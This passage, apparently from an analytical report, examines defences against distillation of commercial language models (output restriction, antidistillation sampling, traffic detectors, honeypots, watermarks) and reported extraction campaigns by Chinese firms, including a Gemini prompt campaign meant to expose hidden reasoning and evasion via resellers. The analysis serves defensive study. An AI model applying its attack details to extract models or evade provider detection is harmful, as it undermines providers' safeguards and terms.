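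A provider's refusals therefore offer limited protection against copying. Even if a model declines every dangerous request, a student model can learn general medical or technical skills from its harmless answers and may then apply them without the teacher's restrictions. Jahan and Sun trained on answers to ordinary questions, which a filter that blocks only dangerous requests would have let through.

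## Tests of defences against extraction

A provider that sells query access still has defences against extraction. To make the copy worse, it can return less information or change its answers so that a student learns less from them. It can look for extraction in its traffic, and detection mainly makes the copyist lose accounts and time. It can also mark its outputs, which doesn't hinder copying but helps to show afterwards that a student was trained on them.

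### Returning less

Hiding logits blocks the attack on the final layer and prevents outsiders from using the most efficient form of distillation. It does little against a student model that trains on text, as the BERT experiments showed, so providers also withhold reasoning. The model still writes its chain of thought, but the provider's software removes it or replaces it with a summary before the customer receives the output. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) points out that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to restrict their services in this way.

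*DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) measured how much such restrictions protect a model. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, coding and general tasks. Jiang applied nine versions of the defences to these answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each resulting set. To estimate how much the defences would worsen answers for customers, Jiang also applied them to the teacher's own test answers. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. The conversation scores are out of 10, and the last two columns show the fall in the teacher's score as a share of its undefended score.

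| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Student, conversation | Loss to users, mathematics | Loss to users, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – | – |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% | 12% |
| Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23% | 1% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% | 0% |
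| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% | 7% |

Only removing the reasoning seriously reduced the student model's performance, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is harder to protect because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

The teacher's mathematics score in that row fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is puzzling because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer. The filter may have deleted or garbled many of the answers too. If so, it also spoiled the student's training data, and the experiment overstates how much hiding reasoning would protect a commercial service and how much it would harm users.

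The other rows are also hard to interpret, because the table has no score for the student before distillation. The student was already a capable model, and if distillation improved it only slightly, no defence could have prevented much improvement. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family.

### Why useful answers are good training data

Jiang attributes the weak results to a conflict in every defence of this kind. Distillation teaches a student to match responses to prompts, which is also what customers pay for. A paraphrase that keeps an answer's meaning also keeps most of what a student can learn from it. Wrong answers hurt customers sooner than they hurt the copyist. At the highest rate tested, they lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 23% for users and the student's by 2%.

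A provider can avoid this conflict only by withholding something that copyists need but customers don't. The model's reasoning is one candidate, since many customers want only the result. However, hiding the reasoning makes the result harder to check for customers who need to do so.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning to remove the self-talk it often contains, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words give readers almost no information, but they have a large effect on a student's training because they are hard for the student to predict. With the next-token loss described earlier, a token that the student gives a probability of 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. The defence aims to change the training signal while keeping the information for readers.

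### Changing answers so that they teach less

Antidistillation sampling interferes with the choice of each token. The provider can't see the copyist's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems and calculates which changes to the proxy's weights would increase that loss. Then, as the main model writes an answer, the provider estimates how far training on each possible next token v would push the proxy in that harmful direction. It adds this estimate, Δ(v), to the token's logit z(v):

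z′(v) = z(v) + λ · Δ(v)

The provider converts the new scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual. The setting λ controls the strength of the defence. In an invented example, three tokens have logits of 2, 1.5 and −3, which give probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0.4%. If the additions are 0, 1 and 1, the probabilities become 37%, 62% and 0.7%. The plausible token that harms the student more is now more likely than the other plausible token, while the implausible one stays rare.

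*Antidistillation Sampling* reports that students learned much less from such text than from ordinary samples, even when the teacher was equally accurate. But accuracy doesn't measure everything a customer notices. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the altered reasoning could switch into another language midway through answering an English question. The method also relies on the proxy resembling the real student. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard version uses one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy for every attacker.

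Other defences change the answers in other ways. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) prompts the teacher to write in an altered style, which requires no proxy. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes a defence that retrains only the teacher's final layer, moving its probabilities away from a proxy's while keeping its answers useful. In trace rewriting, a language model rewrites each answer before the customer sees it.

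*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering ten defences and six extraction methods. Its experiments on defences that alter answers used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 1,000 queries. The table shows the student's average accuracy on six tests. The DOGe defence retrains the final layer.

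| How the copyist trains the student | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On answers to a fixed list of prompts | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| On answers to templates and follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| To prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest fall was 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student did slightly better with the defence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which introduced trace rewriting, had reported a far stronger effect. In its tests, the defence lowered a student's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to about 10%, close to the score from guessing.

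This may be partly because the October students had learned little from the teacher in the first place. In a separate experiment with Llama models, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that the student trained on a fixed list of prompts scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. Since the extra answers did not improve the score, most of the student's ability probably came from the base model. The benchmark shows that a defence can work against one training method and fail against another, but it is a weak test of how much a defence could reduce the ability of an otherwise successful copy.

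### Making many accounts less useful

The method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, published in May 2026, relies on another difference between customers and copyists, the number of accounts they use. An ordinary customer has one, whereas someone quickly collecting a large training set usually needs many. The provider therefore leaves the answers within each account unchanged but makes answers to different accounts resemble one another.

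A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. Under this defence, the provider sorts each prompt into one of thousands of groups by meaning and counts how many prompts from that group the account has sent. It then generates the random numbers from a secret key, the group and the count. An account's third and fourth prompts in a group get unrelated random numbers, so its owner sees normal variety. When two accounts each send their third prompt in the same group, both prompts get the same numbers, so the answers tend to be alike.

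The paper analyses the gap between a student's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. In a simplified case without prompts, the bound on this gap normally shrinks as 1/√(KT) when K accounts each collect T samples. When every account receives the same samples, the bound shrinks only as 1/√T, which is ten times larger for 100 accounts. With real prompts, the number of groups that the copyist's questions fall into replaces K, and the bound includes further error terms. The protection is therefore strongest against someone copying a narrow skill and weakens as the questions cover more subjects.

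The experiments used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and sent it every problem in ten wordings. Unlike DistillGuard, they report the students' scores before copying, so readers can calculate how much of the improvement survived.

| Test and student | Before copying | Ordinary answers | Defended answers | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
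| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The defence made every copy worse, but the student models still kept more than half of their gains. Asking each problem in ten wordings also favours the defence, which removes the most variety when questions are repeated.

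In an experiment with image generators, the defence depended heavily on sorting the queries correctly. The researchers spread a million requests over 50 accounts and measured how far the student's pictures were from real ones, with lower scores being better. Full sharing of random numbers raised the score from 8.5 to 29.8. When the accounts shared only 70% of the randomness and the provider sorted 70% of requests correctly, the score was 9.2, so the student's pictures were only slightly worse.

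This scheme does not make the service worse for customers with a single account, because their answers follow the same probabilities as before. Organisations that query from several accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, would get less varied answers, and the paper recommends giving them a separate form of access.

### Detecting extraction in traffic

A detector monitors queries and can leave every answer unchanged. Karchmer's theorem rules out a general guarantee for such monitoring, but a detector may still catch the attackers a provider actually faces. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) presents a detector that analyses queries in batches, since a single extraction query often looks ordinary.

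The detector first converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning. It then compares a new batch with a batch of past queries that the provider believes to be normal, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = a + b − 2c

Here a is the average similarity between queries within the normal batch, b is the average within the new batch, and c is the average between the two batches. If all three are 0.6, the result is zero. If the new queries resemble one another more closely (b = 0.8) and resemble the normal ones less (c = 0.5), the result rises to 0.4. The provider compares many pairs of normal batches and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of those results fall below it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

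The researchers tested 14 combinations of normal and extraction queries in batches of 1,500. The detector raised an alarm on 0.3% of normal batches and on every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which one query in ten was an extraction query, and 59.0% when it was one in twenty. The results depended on a clean record of normal traffic. When extraction queries made up 5% of that record, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

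The normal queries in these tests came from particular tasks, such as classifying film reviews or answering medical questions. A general chatbot receives a much wider mixture, which makes extraction harder to see. The October benchmark, which shares two authors with the June paper, tested the same detector on batches of 50 queries. The detector caught every batch from the attack that generates templates and follow-up questions, but none from the attack that uses a fixed list of prompts, most of which real users had written. This failure deserves some weight because the two shared authors had no obvious reason to understate their own method's performance.

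The MMD detector raised no false alarms in the benchmark, but the benchmark used only four batches of normal queries. Four batches are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, and that difference can determine whether a detector is usable.

### False alarms and pooled evidence

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which are extracting its model. Its detector flags 99% of the extracting accounts and, wrongly, 1% of the others. It therefore flags 99 extracting accounts and 9,999 ordinary ones. Only about 1% of the flagged accounts are extracting the model, so closing all of them would mostly harm ordinary customers.

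Combining evidence from related accounts raises the odds of extraction quickly. An alarm is 99 times as likely for an extracting account as for an ordinary one (99% against 1%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 101 after one alarm. Suppose the provider has linked three accounts to the same operator, and the group is as likely to be extracting as a single account was before any alarm. A second alarm in the group makes the odds roughly even, and a third makes them 97 to 1 in favour of extraction.

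The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. They often aren't, because the employees of one company may all send unusual queries for the same innocent reason.

Pooling also gives the detector more data. On five of the 14 combinations, Liu, Guo and Dong varied the batch size while keeping the copyist's share at one query in twenty. The detector caught 1.2% of batches of 100 queries and 74.4% of batches of 1,500. Batch size matters because each account in a large operation may contribute only a small part of the total. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates this pattern in its campaigns, where a distillation account looks like a casual user's at first. Pooling unrelated accounts would make detection harder, since their normal queries would dilute the copyist's.

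*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a way to pool evidence without first knowing which accounts belong together. The method scores all the activity in each period without using account identities, then checks which accounts keep appearing in the suspicious periods. It is meant for coordinated manipulation in general, and the paper doesn't test it on model extraction.

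### Wasting a copyist's queries

A provider that suspects extraction can also steer the copyist towards material of little use. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested this defence, a "knowledge honeypot", in June. It targets extraction programs that search each answer for new terms and ask about those next. The provider prepares a network of 1,500 true but obscure topics, such as abandoned medical theories. When a session looks suspicious, the provider mentions one of these topics in its answer. If the program asks about it, the reply mentions three more, so the copyist uses up queries on facts that barely help the student model.

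With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a budget of 500 queries, the honeypot reduced a Llama student's average agreement with the teacher from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. On one medical test, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. The honeypot had almost no effect on programs that don't use earlier answers to choose their questions.

Dai and Dong report that the defence did not make the service worse for users, because none of 8,242 benchmark questions triggered it. Benchmark questions are a poor substitute for real customer use, however, because the suspicion score rises as a session continues. In a further test of heavy legitimate use, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, under the alarm threshold of 0.6, but up to 5% of heavy users might have crossed it.

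Copyists who adapt to a defence can often weaken it, though in several of the 2026 tests their copies became worse as a result.

### Marking outputs to identify a student

A statistical watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to select part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, as "green". It adds a small amount to the logit of each green token before the model picks the next token, then makes a new selection for the following position. Over a long text, green tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

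A student trained on watermarked text learns a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favours in the same contexts. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Sander and colleagues (2024) showed that these traces can survive training even when only a small part of the student's data is watermarked. They called such watermarks "radioactive".

To test a suspected student, the provider has it write n tokens and counts the green ones, g. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should produce about γn of them. The provider calculates how far the count is from that expectation:

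z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a suspect model generates 1,000 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 250. If the provider counts 300, z is 3.65, and an unmarked model would score at least that high in about one in 7,500 tests.

The October benchmark tested three kinds of mark, and none reliably identified the students. The radioactive watermark gave the most worrying result. For the student that learned from follow-up questions, the test found a pattern so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 40 million tests. The test gave almost the same figure for a student trained on the teacher's unmarked answers, so it must have responded to something other than the watermark. It might also flag a model that had never learned from the provider's outputs. The students had trained on only 1,000 answers, and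 a larger marked data set might leave a clearer trace.

The benchmark also tested DuFFin, which needs no watermark and compares a suspect model's answers to selected questions with the teacher's. When each of three copied models was paired with each of four models that weren't copies, DuFFin gave the copy the higher score in only two of the 12 pairs. A Qwen model that wasn't a copy got the highest score, probably because it came from the same family as the teacher.

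Marks changed the students' accuracy by no more than 0.7 points. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on image generators, observes that this kind of evidence becomes available only after the copying is over, when a suspected model or its outputs appear. To use a mark as evidence, a provider would also need to run the same test on comparable models that it knows were not trained on marked text.

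## Reported extraction campaigns against commercial models

Watermarks and similar tests don't yet identify copied models reliably, so a company that accuses a rival of extraction relies mainly on its own account records. It can use these to estimate how many requests a campaign involved, what the users asked for and who was behind it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported such findings in February 2026. Three US agencies followed in September with accusations against six Chinese companies.

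### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

The first prominent accusation came soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese copying. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation and that OpenAI had investigated DeepSeek.

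OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, alleging that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using third-party routing services and unauthorised resellers. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also claimed to have detected new methods designed to evade its defences. FDD calls the letter new evidence, but the allegations FDD lists include no count of accounts, requests or tokens, so they don't show the size of the campaign.

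In the peer-review exchange published with their 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written answers. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve R1, though external data does not necessarily come from a competitor's model.

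R1-Zero, the earlier version of R1, learned to reason without worked examples, which suggests that DeepSeek could have developed much of R1's ability by itself. DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's answers elsewhere in training.

### An attempt that Google says it stopped

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's letter, described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Gemini normally gives users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts told it to write its thinking in the same language as the user's question, apparently to make it reveal the full text. From the range of questions, Google inferred that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

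Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The 100,000 prompts therefore show the scale of the attempt, and the senders may have received little of what they wanted. CNAS nevertheless includes the campaign in its discussion of extracted tokens, converting the prompts into 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. That conversion assumes each prompt produced a long and useful answer, which is doubtful if the defence worked.

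Google also named no company or country. It attributed extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its leading models by government-backed hacking groups. CNAS acknowledges that Google named nobody, but later lists Google among the companies that attributed campaigns with high confidence to particular Chinese entities.

### Anthropic's figures for three companies

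On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published a much fuller account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

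The three companies differed greatly in how much they allegedly extracted and for what purpose. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Some were requests for Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought for training a student model. Others were requests to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

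Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges on coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer. Anthropic says Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, almost four fifths of the total, and concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

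To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure that the accounts used. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it strongly suggests that people at these companies sent the requests. However, Anthropic published only descriptions of the evidence, not the metadata outsiders would need to check them.

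The totals also depend on how Anthropic decided which requests belonged to a campaign. In one case, a reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for its decisions, and it could have counted unrelated customers' requests or missed some that the companies sent.

### How much text the exchanges contained

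The usual estimate of the volume comes from Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published the same day. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He left out DeepSeek, but its share of the exchanges is too small to change the result much.

CNAS compares this estimate with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which it says Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the extracted text would exceed that data set by "orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. The table shows Lambert's total divided in proportion to each company's exchanges, as a check on this claim.

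| Company | Exchanges | Share of exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.4–3.6 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 31–82 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 118–314 billion | 18–49 |

CNAS's statement is wrong for DeepSeek, whose share is smaller than R1's data set. It is an exaggeration for the other two, because even MiniMax's highest figure is less than 100 times as large. The statement also fails if the total is divided equally, since each company would then have 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's data. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated R1's data at about 4 billion tokens, which would raise every multiple by 60%, but DeepSeek's share would still be smaller than the data set, and MiniMax's would be at most 79 times its size.

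The estimate also depends on Lambert's assumption about length. Coding agents often resend a long history of earlier steps with every request, so an exchange can involve many thousands of tokens but contain only a short new answer. If the average new answer were 2,000 tokens, the two larger campaigns together would have yielded about 33 billion tokens. Comparing sample counts avoids this problem, at least for DeepSeek. The company trained the models distilled from R1 on about 800,000 samples, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to it.

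Lambert thought that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He and his colleagues had fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, and he considered ten times that amount reasonable. The same text would add only 0.4% to 1.1% to the 36 trillion tokens used to pre-train the ordinary Qwen model discussed earlier.

He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model and suspected that a small team had collected them without most of their colleagues knowing. Their effect may have been negligible, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't establish that. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 reasoning traces were enough for a large improvement. Anthropic could also count only the use of Claude that it detected, and DeepSeek may have queried other companies' models.

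### The US agencies' advisory

The US government then took up the companies' accusations. In April 2026, a White House memo referred to "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. The State Department also issued a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as reported in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory published in September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in campaigns going back to at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government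 probably knew.

The agencies say that in late 2025 Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering, customer-service conversations, and creation of images and characters. They accuse StepFun of using Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also say that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

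The advisory asks US companies to do three things:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copyists, so that the answers are less useful for training
- share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign spread across several services

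The experiments described earlier support the advice on sharing most strongly, because detectors performed much better with larger batches of queries, while altering answers had uneven results. Help Net Security reports that the agencies would also let providers move suspected copyists to a weaker model without telling them. A customer flagged by mistake would then receive worse answers and not know to complain.

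The agencies make a much stronger claim about the effect of distillation than Anthropic's figures can support. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. A large campaign shows that a company wanted a model's answers, but not how much those answers improved its own model, which also depends on the company's other training data and methods. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models and skills but don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, or explain how they know which models were trained on the answers.

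### Whether the advisory's dates fit

The models' release dates provide an independent check on some of the agencies' claims. The agencies list US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They describe R1 as the model released in early 2025 and don't mention later versions of either model in their account of DeepSeek. Most of the listed US models didn't exist when DeepSeek released the original R1 and V3.

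| Period | DeepSeek's releases | US models on the agencies' list that were first released in this period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Updated V3 (March), updated R1 (May) | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| June to August 2025 | V3.1 (August) | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
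| September to December 2025 | V3.2, experimental (September) and final (December) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". No OpenAI product has exactly these names, but they may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

DeepSeek therefore can't have trained the original R1 on Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agencies meant later versions of R1, DeepSeek could have used most of the models on the list. FDD mentions that some developers suspected DeepSeek of using Gemini for its updated R1, which would fit the dates. But a campaign that ended in mid-2025, as the agencies describe, still couldn't have used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

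The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, so of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied answers for that training run. The figure is still incomplete, since it excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated in the report.

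The agencies' account of MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say it used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025, but MiniMax released M2 in October and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. MiniMax later released updated versions of M2, so the agencies may have meant one of those.

The agencies' list for Moonshot raises a different difficulty because it includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Training on that model's outputs doesn't require unauthorised access, so including it blurs the agencies' own distinction between legitimate and malicious distillation.

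The campaigns may still have happened despite these mistakes. The agencies may have compiled an accurate list of models that DeepSeek queried and then attached it to the wrong versions of DeepSeek's models. But the advisory is unreliable about whose answers were used to train which model, which is the most important information for judging the effect of distillation.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

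The most prominent claim about a single model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available, with 2.7 trillion parameters. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios cited information held by the US government and said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. The agencies repeated the accusation in September and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data.

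Moonshot had only about 18 days of possible access to Fable 5 before K3's announcement, three in June and fifteen in July. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and disabled it worldwide on 12 June to comply with a government order. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the order remained in force until 30 June. Customers could use the model again from 1 July.

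Eighteen days is enough to collect many answers, especially for a company that already had accounts. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model shows how quickly a campaign can change targets. Moonshot could then have used the answers for some late fine-tuning. But it must have done nearly all of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 came out, and reinforcement learning and testing also take time. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot announced its test results on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. That left eleven days for more changes, but they couldn't have affected the announced results.

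Other evidence links K3 to Claude, but not specifically to Fable 5. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant proportion of them. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on a teacher's text, particularly its reasoning, because the student learns to reproduce phrases that appear there often.

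K3 could have learned such phrases from older Claude models, which the agencies accuse Moonshot of querying from mid-2025 onwards. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February also predate Fable 5 by months. Some of Claude's text may also have reached K3 through public web pages. It is therefore considerably more plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on some of Claude's outputs than that Fable 5 contributed much to K3.

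Researchers quoted in the South China Morning Post objected more broadly that the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The US government has since published the September advisory, but its short entry on Moonshot still contains no explanation of how the agencies traced Fable 5's answers into K3.

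### China's replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander". After the accusation about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce issued a statement that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University describes as Beijing's first direct response to the claims about Moonshot. According to the center's introduction to the translated statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

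There is good evidence that US companies distil other companies' models, including Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital, a US investment firm, says that the American developer Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. US companies may also have distilled one another's models. Engadget reports that OpenAI said Elon Musk had admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI.

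The Thinking Machines case differs from the alleged campaigns in how the company obtained the text. Moonshot released K2.5 openly, and Sequoia describes Thinking Machines' use of it as lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. The ministry's comparison therefore supports the view that distillation is a normal technique, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

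### From collected answers to a finished model

A provider can see the requests it receives but not what the sender does with the answers. The sender might train on them, filter out most of them, use them to grade another model or abandon the experiment. Anthropic's account of MiniMax comes closest to following the whole process, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Even then, Anthropic saw only the requests and the finished model.

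CNAS tries to fill this gap by reasoning from the companies' behaviour. It argues that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they put so much into distillation without benefiting. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and suggests that Chinese developers may depend on distilled data because China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed.

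This makes some benefit likely but doesn't show how large it is. The agencies say the companies cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and data this cheap could be worth collecting even for a modest improvement. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks that losing access would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily. He expects it to hurt independent companies more than large technology firms, which have their own data, and believes that a domestic data industry would grow to meet demand. Like CNAS, he gives a judgement about the market without measuring the effect.

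The strengths and weaknesses of the finished models are also inconclusive evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics, compared with its high scores on popular tests, could be a sign of distillation. CNAS points out that this kind of uneven pattern would also appear if a developer with limited resources had concentrated on the most commercially useful skills.

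The accusers also have reasons to emphasise the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, some of which sell similar services for much less. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that unrecognised distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The US government wants to preserve the country's lead and justify restrictions on Chinese firms. The accused companies and the Chinese government have an equally clear interest in denying the accusations, since the US has threatened sanctions.

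Independent auditors could check much of the evidence about accounts if the providers shared their logs. To measure what the answers contributed, the auditors would also need the accused companies' training data and records, which none of the US accusers has claimed to have.

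## What the gap between closed and open-weight models shows

Outsiders can't examine the accused companies' training records, so some analysts look for signs of extraction in the finished models. These companies make most of the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by only a few months. Extraction could explain the short lag, but so could several other things.

### How researchers measure the lag

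Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed models on this index at three months. Its May 2026 update put the average lag since January at four months.

A lag in months compares dates, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, spells out:

gap = D − T

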